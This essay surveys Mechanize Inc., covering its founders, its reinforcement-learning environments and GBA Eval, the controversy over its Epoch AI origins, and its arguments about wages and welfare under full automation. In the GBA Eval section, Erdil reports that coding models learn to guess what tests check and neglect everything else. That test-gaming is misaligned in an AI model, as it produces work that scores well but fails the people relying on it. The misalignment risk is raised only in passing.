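# Mechanize's essays for the full automation of labor

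## What is Mechanize, and why did its founding cause a backlash?

Mechanize, Inc. is a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and sells them to AI laboratories. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in April 2025. Their stated aim is full automation, in which machines can do all economically valuable work without human workers. This goes well beyond the more usual promise of augmentation, in which AI helps people do their jobs without replacing them.

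The company sells nothing to the public, so most people know it through its founders' essays. In them, the founders argue that machines will take over all human labor, that nobody can prevent this, and that it will make most people far richer. They also argue that the case that AI will destroy humanity lacks evidence.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that studies trends in AI, such as how quickly models improve and how they might affect the economy. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022 and became its associate director, and Erdil and Barnett were researchers there. Epoch also makes benchmarks, which are sets of graded tasks for comparing models. The best known is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Both people who worried about AI and people who wanted more of it used Epoch's numbers.

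*Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on April 17, 2025, promised virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". The founders acknowledged that this was still far off, because current models were unreliable, handled long documents poorly and could not carry out long plans without going badly wrong. They proposed to simulate what people do at their jobs so that AI agents could learn the missing skills through practice.

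They measured the market by wages. Workers in the United States earn around $18 trillion a year in total, and workers worldwide around $60 trillion, which the founders called "absurdly large". They seem to reason that an employer would pay up to a worker's salary for a machine that did the work equally well. Total wages are a very rough forecast of Mechanize's revenue, and a better guide to what workers stand to lose. If several labs sell equivalent machine labor, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the machines, and customers keep most of the saving. Cheaper labor could also make it worthwhile to pay for a great deal of work that nobody pays for now.

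Barnett added on X that the company was a bet on broad automation over "geniuses in a data center". The phrase echoes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has described AI as a mass of brilliant researchers working on the hardest problems in science. Mechanize's founders expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs across the economy. This was a commercial judgment, but it also became part of their defense, because an AI that does routine office work sounds less alarming than a data center full of superhuman scientists.

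### What the company sells

Mechanize's product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment. RL trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behavior that scores well. An RL environment supplies the task, the tools for attempting it and a grader that scores the result. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) lists the parts of a programming environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader.

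Suppose a lab wants to train a model to fix bugs. It gives the model a codebase that contains a bug and a prompt that describes it. The model reads the files, changes some of them and runs the program to check the result. When it stops, the grader might run tests the model has never seen and turn the outcome into a score. The lab repeats this many times on many tasks, adjusting the model to make high-scoring approaches more likely.

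In this process, Mechanize only builds the environment. It says on its website that it does not train models, that its customers are the leading AI labs, and that it plans no consumer products for the foreseeable future. Besiroglu said at the launch that the immediate focus was white-collar work, because manual work would need robots. The focus soon narrowed to software engineering, where, as Dina points out, a machine can grade the work. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure.

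The same kind of setup can serve as an eval, a set of graded tasks that measures a model without training it. In May 2026, Mechanize released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write from scratch a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Mechanize justified the eval by arguing that public evals sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models can program.

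### The objection to the goal

Many of the people who attacked the launch did not share the founders' goal. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), a *Fortune* story published six days after the announcement, described widespread ridicule on social media. Other startups had also promised to replace human workers, but only in particular departments or tasks, while Mechanize wanted to automate all work.

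Dyos reports two answers that Besiroglu gave to the news site TechCrunch. The first was that human wages would rise, because people become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform. The second was that wages are only part of economic well-being, since people also receive rents, dividends and government welfare.

These answers are hard to reconcile. The first describes an economy in which AI can't do some jobs, but the company's stated purpose is to automate all of them. Erdil said more explicitly on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, around the time of the launch, that he expected wages to rise at first and eventually fall, with people living on the capital they own. The defense of full automation therefore depends on the second answer, which works only for people who own assets or whose government pays them.

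In June 2025 the founders spoke to Roose for the *New York Times*. Besiroglu told him they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Asked about the ethics of automating people's jobs, Barnett said that if society becomes much wealthier, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". Roose found the pitch "strangely devoid of empathy" for those workers. He also noted that the company had no new policies to offer on the safety net or retraining.

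Barnett's reply is a claim about totals, so it could be true even if many people end up worse off, and he doesn't say who would compensate them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*, a newsletter post that quotes the interview at length, raises this concern from a fairly sympathetic position. Its writer would welcome an automated economy and thinks it could free warehouse staff and cleaners from work they never wanted. But the writer thinks automation is good only if the people now in those jobs end up better off, and expects a startup that depends on investors to eventually put the investors first. The writer's example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and changed its structure because it needed money.

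### The objections about Epoch

Other critics were upset because the founders had come from Epoch, and said little about wages. Many of these critics belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI.

Part of their complaint was about Epoch's neutrality. An institute that measures AI progress is useful to all sides only if they trust that it has no stake in the result. One X user, whom Dyos quotes, took the launch as "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Epoch's account reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which looked to some like an endorsement. Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month after announcing a company that would sell to the labs whose models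 Epoch evaluates. Epoch had already lost some trust in January 2025, when it came out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed at the institute and defended it. He said that its staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him about AI risk regularly built on its work. He also said that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence on AI risk, had grown more skeptical of that risk as he learned more, and on balance favored faster development, partly because his older relatives might live to benefit. His candor probably made matters worse with those critics who had hoped that the three departing researchers were exceptions.

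Epoch had also received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving that is among the largest funders of work on AI risk. Some critics simplified this to the charge that safety money had paid for AI acceleration. But the grants went to Epoch and paid for research that Epoch published, and the backers Mechanize lists on its website are all private investors. The founders did bring experience and reputations to Mechanize that they had built partly through work Open Philanthropy funded.

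It is harder to say how much the founders owed Epoch's supporters. Epoch had asked effective altruists for donations in early 2023 to cover its costs through September 2025, and was still recruiting among them in December 2024. A donor could reasonably have assumed that Epoch shared some of their goals. One participant in the debate compared the case to a progressive advocacy group that moves toward the center while still spending progressives' donations, but conceded that Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. Others replied that Epoch had never taken a position on safety. The founders had also been open about their opinions. Barnett and Erdil had spent hours on Epoch's podcast explaining why the usual arguments about AI risk did not persuade them.

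Nobody in the dispute pointed to a specific promise that the founders had broken. The worry about conflicts of interest looks like a better complaint than the charge of betrayal because it doesn't depend on a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for the use of its benchmarks. A funder could have put that kind of question in writing beforehand.

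### The objection that Mechanize speeds up dangerous AI

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, replied to Besiroglu on X that his company was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor. Her criticism reflects a concern about dual use. Training on realistic jobs is supposed to make models better at planning, recovering from mistakes and working alone for long stretches. The same abilities would help an AI system that does AI research, or one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, which researchers call misalignment.

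The founders' answer depended heavily on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Besiroglu and Erdil told Patel that they did not expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until about 2040 to 2045. On that schedule, practical automation would bring years of benefit before any superhuman AI arrived. They also thought that delay would be harmful, because people die every year whom a richer world might have saved. Some critics agreed that the plan made sense given these beliefs but disputed the beliefs. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is only a few years off, the same work mainly shortens the time left to prepare for it. One of the company's investors defended the founders to effective altruists, saying that the big labs' "geniuses" program worried him far more than economically useful AI did.

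Some people thought all this attention made a tiny company seem more important than it was. They said startups with enormous ambitions usually fail, and The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that Mechanize had "no real shot at taking anyone's job".

### The company by late 2026

Mechanize did better than that forecast implied, at least as a business. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new money bought only about 2% of the company. The month comes from 凤凰网, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) links to the company's announcement of the round.

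The investors listed on Mechanize's website include Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe. The website also lists Daniel Gross, Sholto Douglas, Marcus Abramovitch and Patel, who therefore had a stake in the company whose founders he interviewed. 凤凰网 adds Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. The website describes Mechanize's customers only as leading AI labs.

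By August 2026, Mechanize had about 35 staff, and Google was in talks to pay it more than $1.5 billion. According to Dina, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively, so Mechanize could keep selling to others. Google's coding agents had a reputation for trailing those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE, and Mechanize's environments are mostly for coding.

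Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *Business Insider*. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. The final price is unclear because 新浪网 repeats only the figure from the talks. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi.

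This is decent evidence that a leading lab thought the company's people and methods could improve its models, and it weakens the argument that Mechanize was too small to worry about. It is not evidence that training environments can automate whole occupations, since Google was paying for help with programming.

### The essays in order

Six texts on the company's website, all from 2025, introduce the founders' outlook. In later essays, the founders wrote about life after full automation, whether anyone can steer technology, and predictions of AI doom.

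- **April 17, 2025:** *Announcing Mechanize Inc.* sets out the goal and the market.
- **Later in 2025:** *How to fully automate software engineering* applies the goal to the founders' first target.
- **Later in 2025:** *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes training models on a vastly larger range of tasks, including the rebuilding of existing software.
- **Later in 2025:** *Sweatshop data is over* makes the case for skilled specialists over cheap contract labor in producing training data.
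- **Later in 2025:** *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* explains why labs should pay more for well-made tasks.
- **Later in 2025:** *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* extends the bet on broad automation to medicine.

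## How does Mechanize expect AI to learn whole jobs?

Mechanize's founders expect models to learn jobs much as they learned language, from a huge amount of varied training material. For jobs, that material is practice, and they want thousands of realistic environments with graders that score the work correctly. They developed the idea in four essays between May and August 2025. In 2026 the company published an eval that gives an example of what it considers a good task.

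### The missing data

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) began *How to fully automate software engineering* with the puzzle that engineers had to supervise coding agents closely, even though models already did better than most human engineers on narrow coding tasks. The agents were unreliable, handled long contexts poorly and could act on their own only in a narrow range of situations, despite having trained on far more data than any person encounters in a lifetime.

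The founders concluded that models lacked the right data. They conceded that current learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain, but did not infer, as some skeptics do, that the whole approach will fail. They compared the lack of data to training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on only the text available in 1980, when no amount of computing power would have made up for the missing text. The internet had since supplied enough text to teach models language, but not enough data of any kind to make them dependable workers.

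The founders proposed training a model first on data from professionals doing the job, then with reinforcement learning (RL). If the model fails every time, RL has no successes to reinforce, so the human examples must first teach it to succeed occasionally.

They thought the environments of 2025 were much too crude for the second stage. A person who trained in one would have to learn software engineering without internet access or standard features of common tools, and without working with more than two people at once. Grading was also a problem. A program can easily check whether a code change passes a thorough set of tests, but it can't easily check whether the code will be maintainable, or whether an agent understood a customer who had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

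The founders expected models trained in a wide enough variety of environments to stop overfitting to particular tasks and become generally capable agents. Such a model could learn on the job from its own successes and failures, without a custom grader. The plan depends heavily on this step, because nobody can build an environment for everything people do at work.

### Replication training

Three weeks later, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposed a way to get the variety. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a general language model for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, because it had trained on so much varied text. The founders thought RL was still at the stage before GPT-3, and that training across thousands of environments would bring a similar advance.

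Labs train language models on books, articles and forum posts that already exist, but someone has to make the environments for RL. The founders wanted a similar stock of material for RL and settled on existing software. In replication training, a model rebuilds a program and gets a score for how closely the copy behaves like the original.

For example, a model might be asked to recreate a small tool that encrypts files. The people who build the task write a detailed specification of what the tool does and keep the original as the reference implementation. The model writes its own version from the specification. The grader then runs both programs on the same inputs and gives the model a high score if the outputs match. The founders suggested starting with obscure encryption tools like this one and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

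To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model would have to follow long instructions exactly, notice and recover from its own mistakes, and keep up the quality of its work over a project that might take a person a month. It would also have to avoid stopping when the tool only looked finished. Coding agents were weak at all of this in 2025.

The founders admitted that replication training has limits. Good tests take a lot of engineering effort to write, and engineers seldom need an exact copy of a program, although they sometimes do when they move software to a new system or replace old code. The founders also doubted that the method would be enough for full automation, since a model that could build complex software from a precise design might still be bad at management and at planning outside software. This doubt is important because a detailed specification removes one of the hardest parts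 of an engineer's job, working out what to build. The founders called replication training a possible bridge to whatever method comes next.

### How much practice would a model need?

The founders measured practice in task-time, the time humans would need to do the tasks a model trains on. They started with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025 that trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them, or a little under six years of working around the clock.

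R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. Raising RL to the scale of the largest pretraining runs would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If task-time grows in proportion, it comes to 50 million hours, or about 6,000 years. The founders settled on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They assumed that future runs would match R1's in attempts per task and passes through the set of tasks, and acknowledged that they had little data on either.

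They then compared the total with the labor behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, each of which took on the order of 10,000 years of human effort by the estimates they cite. The units seem to differ. Estimates of software labor usually count working years of about 2,000 hours, while the founders count task-time around the clock. In working years, R1's problems come to 25 years and the scaled-up run to 25,000. The scaled-up run therefore equals two or three projects the size of GTA V, or more than four using the founders' rounded figure. The comparison understates the size of the job, though an error of this size matters little in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

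### Who should build the tasks, and at what price?

The next two essays were about quality. Labs had long paid contractors a few dollars an hour to label images or write simple examples. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that such data no longer taught models much, and that labs now needed full-time specialists who would spend months building an environment. For example, an environment for training a model in infrastructure engineering should test whether a system survives failures, resists attacks and copes with growth. Coding tools that had mainly learned to pass simple tests often fell short of these requirements.

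The founders supported this by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a Google program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and code. The comparison is good evidence that narrow training produces narrow skill, but weaker evidence that broad reinforcement learning produces broad skill, because GPT-3 got its breadth from training on text.

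Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the dollar value of task quality. They valued the compute needed to produce a million tokens (chunks of text) at $15, the price xAI charged for that much output from its model Grok 4. They assumed that a lab makes 64 attempts at each task per training run, as DeepSeek did with R1, and uses each task in five runs. They also expected attempts to become five times as long within a year.

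| | August 2025 | A year later (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Compute per attempt | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Compute per run (64 attempts) | $96 | $480 |
| Compute over five runs | $480 | $2,400 |

A lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a task would be foolish to save money by buying a bad task for $100. The founders compared this to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

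This is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of how much practice models need. If each task takes a person one working day, 50 million hours of task-time requires about 6 million tasks, which would cost about $15 billion at $2,400 each. Month-long tasks would reduce the number to about 300,000, but they would also be harder to build. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it reasonable for a leading AI company to spend about $1 billion on environments. He agreed with the founders that labs should pay well for environments, but thought the founders had overestimated the average price a year ahead by perhaps ten times or more. API prices are higher than what labs pay for compute, and labs also train on many smaller tasks.

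Mechanize's own staff later described a market that looks closer to Greenblatt's view. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a conversation recorded after Mechanize released its eval in 2026, the engineer Stephen Yang said that labs want very large numbers of cheaper RL environments and pay more per task for evals. Erdil explained that a typical RL run uses each task only a couple of times, while a lab runs a trusted eval repeatedly. He used the tires comparison again, this time for evals. Neither gave prices, so some environments may well cost thousands of dollars. But by the founders' logic, a task that uses little compute doesn't justify a high price.

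### GBA Eval

The eval was GBA Eval, which *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) presented as an example of careful grading. It resembles the replication training in the 2025 essays. The model writes a Game Boy Advance emulator (a program that lets a computer run the console's games) in the programming language Rust. It can observe how a reference emulator responds to any game and any sequence of button presses.

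Mechanize chose this console partly because it has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses in the same game always produce the same pictures. Mechanize recorded sequences of presses that, for example, get a player through the first few levels of a game. The grader feeds each sequence to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, a very accurate existing emulator, and compares every frame. Other tests check the sound and details of the hardware's behavior. According to Epoch AI, which also tracks the results, the gameplay comparison counts most toward the overall score.

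CodeSOTA's *GBA Eval* page lists results for ten models from around the time of the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 53%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 49% and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 with 44% each. GPT-5.4 scored 32%, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 7%, and the other four scored 1% or less. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best agents could do in late 2026. Yang and colleagues warned against reading the ranking as a measure of general programming ability, since it covers only one task.

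Yang said that most of the models tested their emulators by starting a game and pressing nothing. The better ones pressed a button or two to get past the opening menu, but none played the games, so their emulators usually started games well and broke down once play began. Part of the problem is that models are bad at playing games. When Yang gave frontier models five or six hours to get as far as possible in a platform game, they usually reached the first platform but never the second. A person can finish such a game in about half an hour.

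Erdil blamed bad training data for a related habit, in which models learn to guess what tests will check and neglect everything else. Many of the coding tasks they train on come from public repositories, whose tests sometimes check for details that the instructions never mention, such as the internal name of a text box. He gave the example of pop-up windows that close and lose the user's text when the user drags the mouse past the edge while selecting that text. Programmers rarely write a test for this, so a model can score well even if its code has the bug.

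In *GameReplica* (2026), an academic benchmark with a similar design, agents rebuild web games from only the pixels on the screen.

### Do the skills transfer?

GBA Eval offers some evidence on whether RL generalizes, and it is not very encouraging for the founders. Yang said that models are good at writing browser features that pass a well-known public set of tests, but do poorly on a comparable set for the Game Boy Advance. He presumed that labs had trained them on the browser tests and not on the Game Boy Advance ones. If so, the models had learned to satisfy particular tests, and the skill transferred poorly even to another kind of software, which is closer to browser work than law or management is.

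RL also gives a model little to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model gets feedback on every token it predicts in pretraining, whereas in RL on machine-checkable tasks it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information on average, and only when the model passes about half the time. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. Graders that give partial credit, as GBA Eval's does, can provide more information. But the founders want long tasks, which make the problem worse because the model does more work before each grade.

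Erdil sounded less sure of the diagnosis by 2026. In the first essay, the founders called poor generalization "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". In the later conversation, he said he didn't know why models need so much more data than people do, or how to fix the way they handle memory. An employee who has spent six months at a company knows its tools and habits without looking them up, while an agent has to reread the code and consult notes, and often repeats earlier mistakes. Erdil used Dwarkesh Patel's comparison to a series of beginners trying to learn the saxophone, each with only the previous student's notes. He called this memory problem one of the fundamental obstacles to replacing human workers.

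The founders had hoped that good enough training environments would teach models to learn on the job. That may still happen, since outsiders can't tell how close labs have come to the scale the essays called for. But the founders were selling training environments when they wrote the essays, so they had a commercial reason to see a shortage of environments as the main problem.

Greenblatt agreed that better environments would help, but doubted that they would speed up progress beyond its existing trend. He thought that labs had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included the gains. Steady progress needs a constant supply of advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. He counted perhaps two advances in about twenty years that clearly broke the trend, deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining.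 A "GPT-3 moment" for RL would presumably have to be another. This seems like a good reason not to expect a sudden jump, but not a reason to think that environments will stop working.

In their 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that everything changes once AI reaches some level of capability (quoted in Willison, 2026). They chose software engineering because it is unusually exposed to AI.

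Mechanize's founders agree with much of this about the present. They pointed out in 2025 that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that demand for engineers grew anyway. They expected AI to write most code soon while people spent more time planning, testing and coordinating, and suggested that software engineering might be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated. In 2026 Erdil still saw AI as a continuation of the same trend. But the founders disagree with the "won't" in Narayanan and Kapoor's title, because they think a machine can eventually learn to plan and coordinate too. The past success of compilers can't settle whether they're right, since no compiler could plan or coordinate.

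### The founders' timelines and the coding agents of late 2026

Erdil and Besiroglu want to automate everything, but the forecast they gave Patel in April 2025 was a long one. The introduction to the interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, summarizes their forecast as 2045 or later, and they do not appear to have announced a new date since.

Coding agents have improved quickly in the meantime. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. Agents have also done paid work similar to the exercise in replication training. One of Willison's *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* (2026) is about Amazon's official emulator of its own cloud services, which lets programmers test software without paying for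 the services themselves. A large group of agents wrote the emulator in Rust, making 29,684 changes to the code in the first three weeks.

Longer projects still show the gap the founders described in 2025. Google tested agents on 30 large app projects, and the Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 82.2% of the work on average but fully passed only 28% of its runs. A run took almost eight hours and cost about $376. One task was to convert a habit-tracking app into a native Android app, the kind of porting job the founders had named as a real use for replication. The model completed 99% of that task on average but failed all five attempts.

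The founders' forecast that AI would take over writing code well before it took over the engineer's whole job has held up so far. Their date for full automation looks less secure. In May 2025 they listed narrow agentic skills and poor performance over long contexts among models' main limitations. About a year later, Erdil said that staying coherent through a long task was no longer the bottleneck. Memory and judgment may prove much harder to train, but a forecast of 2045 or later depends on these problems, or later ones, taking almost two more decades to solve.

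## Would people be better off if all work were automated?

Most people now live on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say they expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive. But they also expect most people to end up far richer than today, living on investments, rents and government payments from a vastly larger economy.

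Full automation would make people better off only if the economy grew enormously and people who no longer earned wages got a share of it. Mechanize's founders had studied economic growth for years before they wrote the essay, and their case for growth is stronger than their case that people would get a share.

### How output could soar while wages collapse

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries. At that pace, an economy grows tenfold in about nine years.

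They think so mainly because companies can manufacture AI workers. An economy can already reinvest its output in machines and research, but it can't quickly produce more people. If software did people's work, investment would also enlarge the workforce, which would then produce more to invest. They estimated that the computing hardware needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. In a simple model with no technological progress, that price allows 30% growth if the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. But if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, explosive growth would have looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

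Another of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations suggests that most of the wealth may not require full automation, which is Mechanize's goal. Even if machines never learned to do 10% of tasks, output could still rise 100-fold, under a middling assumption about how badly those tasks would hold back the rest. People would then do the scarce work, and would probably earn a lot for it. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this the least robust of their arguments.

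Mechanize's founders had earlier put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warned against confidence in that number. *Life after work* calls a tenfold rise in GDP "a very conservative estimate" of what full automation would bring. The two estimates are compatible because the later one assumes full automation, but the founders had become much more confident by then.

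Barnett (2025) had already explained how wages might fall in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output, and each extra worker adds less if tools, factories and land don't grow as fast as the workforce.

For example, suppose output = capital^0.35 × labor^0.65 and AI multiplies the supply of labor by 1,000. The wage is proportional to output divided by labor.

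| What happens to other inputs | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Capital stays fixed | 89 times as high | 9% of its old level |
| Capital also grows 1,000-fold | 1,000 times as high | Unchanged |
| Capital also grows 1,000-fold, but land is fixed and earns 10% of income | 501 times as high | 50% of its old level |

If capital stays fixed, someone who used to earn $60,000 earns about $5,300 in an economy 89 times as large. The owners of the capital and of the AI workers get almost everything else.

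The table leaves out technological progress, which raises wages along with output. An elevenfold improvement in technology would cancel the wage loss in the first row, and a twofold improvement would cancel the loss in the last. Barnett therefore thought wages might stay level or rise for many years. He expected them to fall eventually, because technology has physical limits and land and energy would remain scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, since workers died and the survivors' labor became more valuable. AI workers don't need food, so the floor on wages would become the cost of running them. Barnett guessed there was a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

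Some economists reply that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Barnett agreed that this guarantees people some work, but pointed out that the pay might not buy enough food. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a model in which wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

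### Could the government pay everyone $150,000 a year?

The founders calculate that if US tax revenue rose tenfold along with GDP, the government could fix Social Security's finances, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of over $150,000 a year.

The arithmetic is correct. In 2025, US GDP was about $30 trillion, federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion, and there were roughly 270 million adults. Ten times that revenue would be $52 trillion, enough to cover the payments, which would cost about $40 trillion, and leave more than the government now spends on everything. But the payments would have to come out of general revenue, because the payroll tax that funds Social Security would cover only about a third of them.

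The bigger problem is the assumption that revenue would grow as fast as GDP. Payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, much of it paid on wages. The corporate income tax supplies less than a tenth. If wages collapsed, the government would lose most of its tax base just as it had to start supporting everyone.

Congress could replace the lost revenue by taxing capital. To collect the same share of GDP as now, it would need an average rate of about 17% on all income, which is less than many wage earners pay today. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (who has a stake in Mechanize), gives the example of an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, the holdings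 there become twice as large as those in the first in a little over eight years at a 5% return, and within a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel conclude that heavy taxes on capital would require countries to cooperate, and that the country attracting the most capital might grow too powerful for the others to punish.

It is also unclear how much the money would buy. In *AI & Jobs*, a direct reply to Mechanize, Leicht agrees that AI should make many goods cheaper. But he points out that growth doesn't always make an old way of life easy to buy. For example, nobody sells the life of a coal miner in 1900, even though it would be cheap at today's prices.

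### Would a larger economy bring better medicine?

The founders also promise cures for chronic diseases and a reversal of aging, which they expect to come mainly from a larger economy. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. The scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, all of which other industries developed for their own purposes. Similarly, penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928, saved few lives until wartime industry learned to ferment it in bulk in the 1940s.

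Erdil and Barnett had argued for betting on broad automation in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimated that research and development caused only about 20% of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

Although the medical examples show that research alone isn't enough, they don't show that it matters less than industry. A much larger economy in 1925 would still have lacked the physics of magnetic resonance, which scientists worked out in the 1930s and 1940s. Productivity figures are also a poor measure of medicine's value. One commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* noted that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on GDP would suggest.

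The post is a reply to Erdil and Barnett. Its author expects companies to automate AI research fairly early because AI researchers are expensive, few rules require a human to do their work, and one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet do this research on its own.

A trial in Kenyan clinics offers the founders some support. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* reports that an AI system helped clinicians document diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed just as often. Better advice was evidently not enough to reduce treatment failures in those clinics, though the trial didn't test whether a richer economy would have reduced them.

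### Would governments keep supporting people they don't need?

The founders' first historical precedent is child labor. Farm families once put children as young as five to work because they couldn't afford not to. As machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school, and governments eventually banned most child labor. The founders think societies may come to see adult work the same way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

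But children could stop working because their parents' wages rose, and in a fully automated economy no one would earn wages to support adults who don't work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also argues that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Full automation would remove that need.

Social spending is better evidence, because it measures what people will do for strangers. The founders note that rich countries spent less than 10% of GDP on pensions, healthcare and other support in the early 20th century, and now spend between 15% and 35%. Leicht takes this trend seriously and expects welfare systems to keep working for some time after full automation, but he doubts they would last. Most taxpayers today work and can imagine losing a job or falling ill. A small class of owners who faced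 neither risk might come to resent supporting everyone else. He cites cuts to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, as evidence that even small and useful payments are vulnerable when recipients have no leverage. If the owners did cut welfare, people without jobs couldn't strike to get it back.

The founders compare a fully automated economy to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. A citizen's minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. In this comparison, humanity would be the citizens and AI the migrants, with perhaps thousands of robots for each person.

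Qatar shows that a small group can live well on work that others do. But its wealth comes mostly from natural gas, and other resource-rich states have treated their people very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of about $8,000 per person, and both were ruled by autocrats from the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. Drago and Laine cite research that traces the Gulf monarchies' welfare states to rulers' fear of revolt, and they expect AI surveillance and drones to greatly reduce that fear. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to urge governments to tax AI tokens while they still have a reason to. But its claim that most people in Oman live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with the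 country's child mortality figures.

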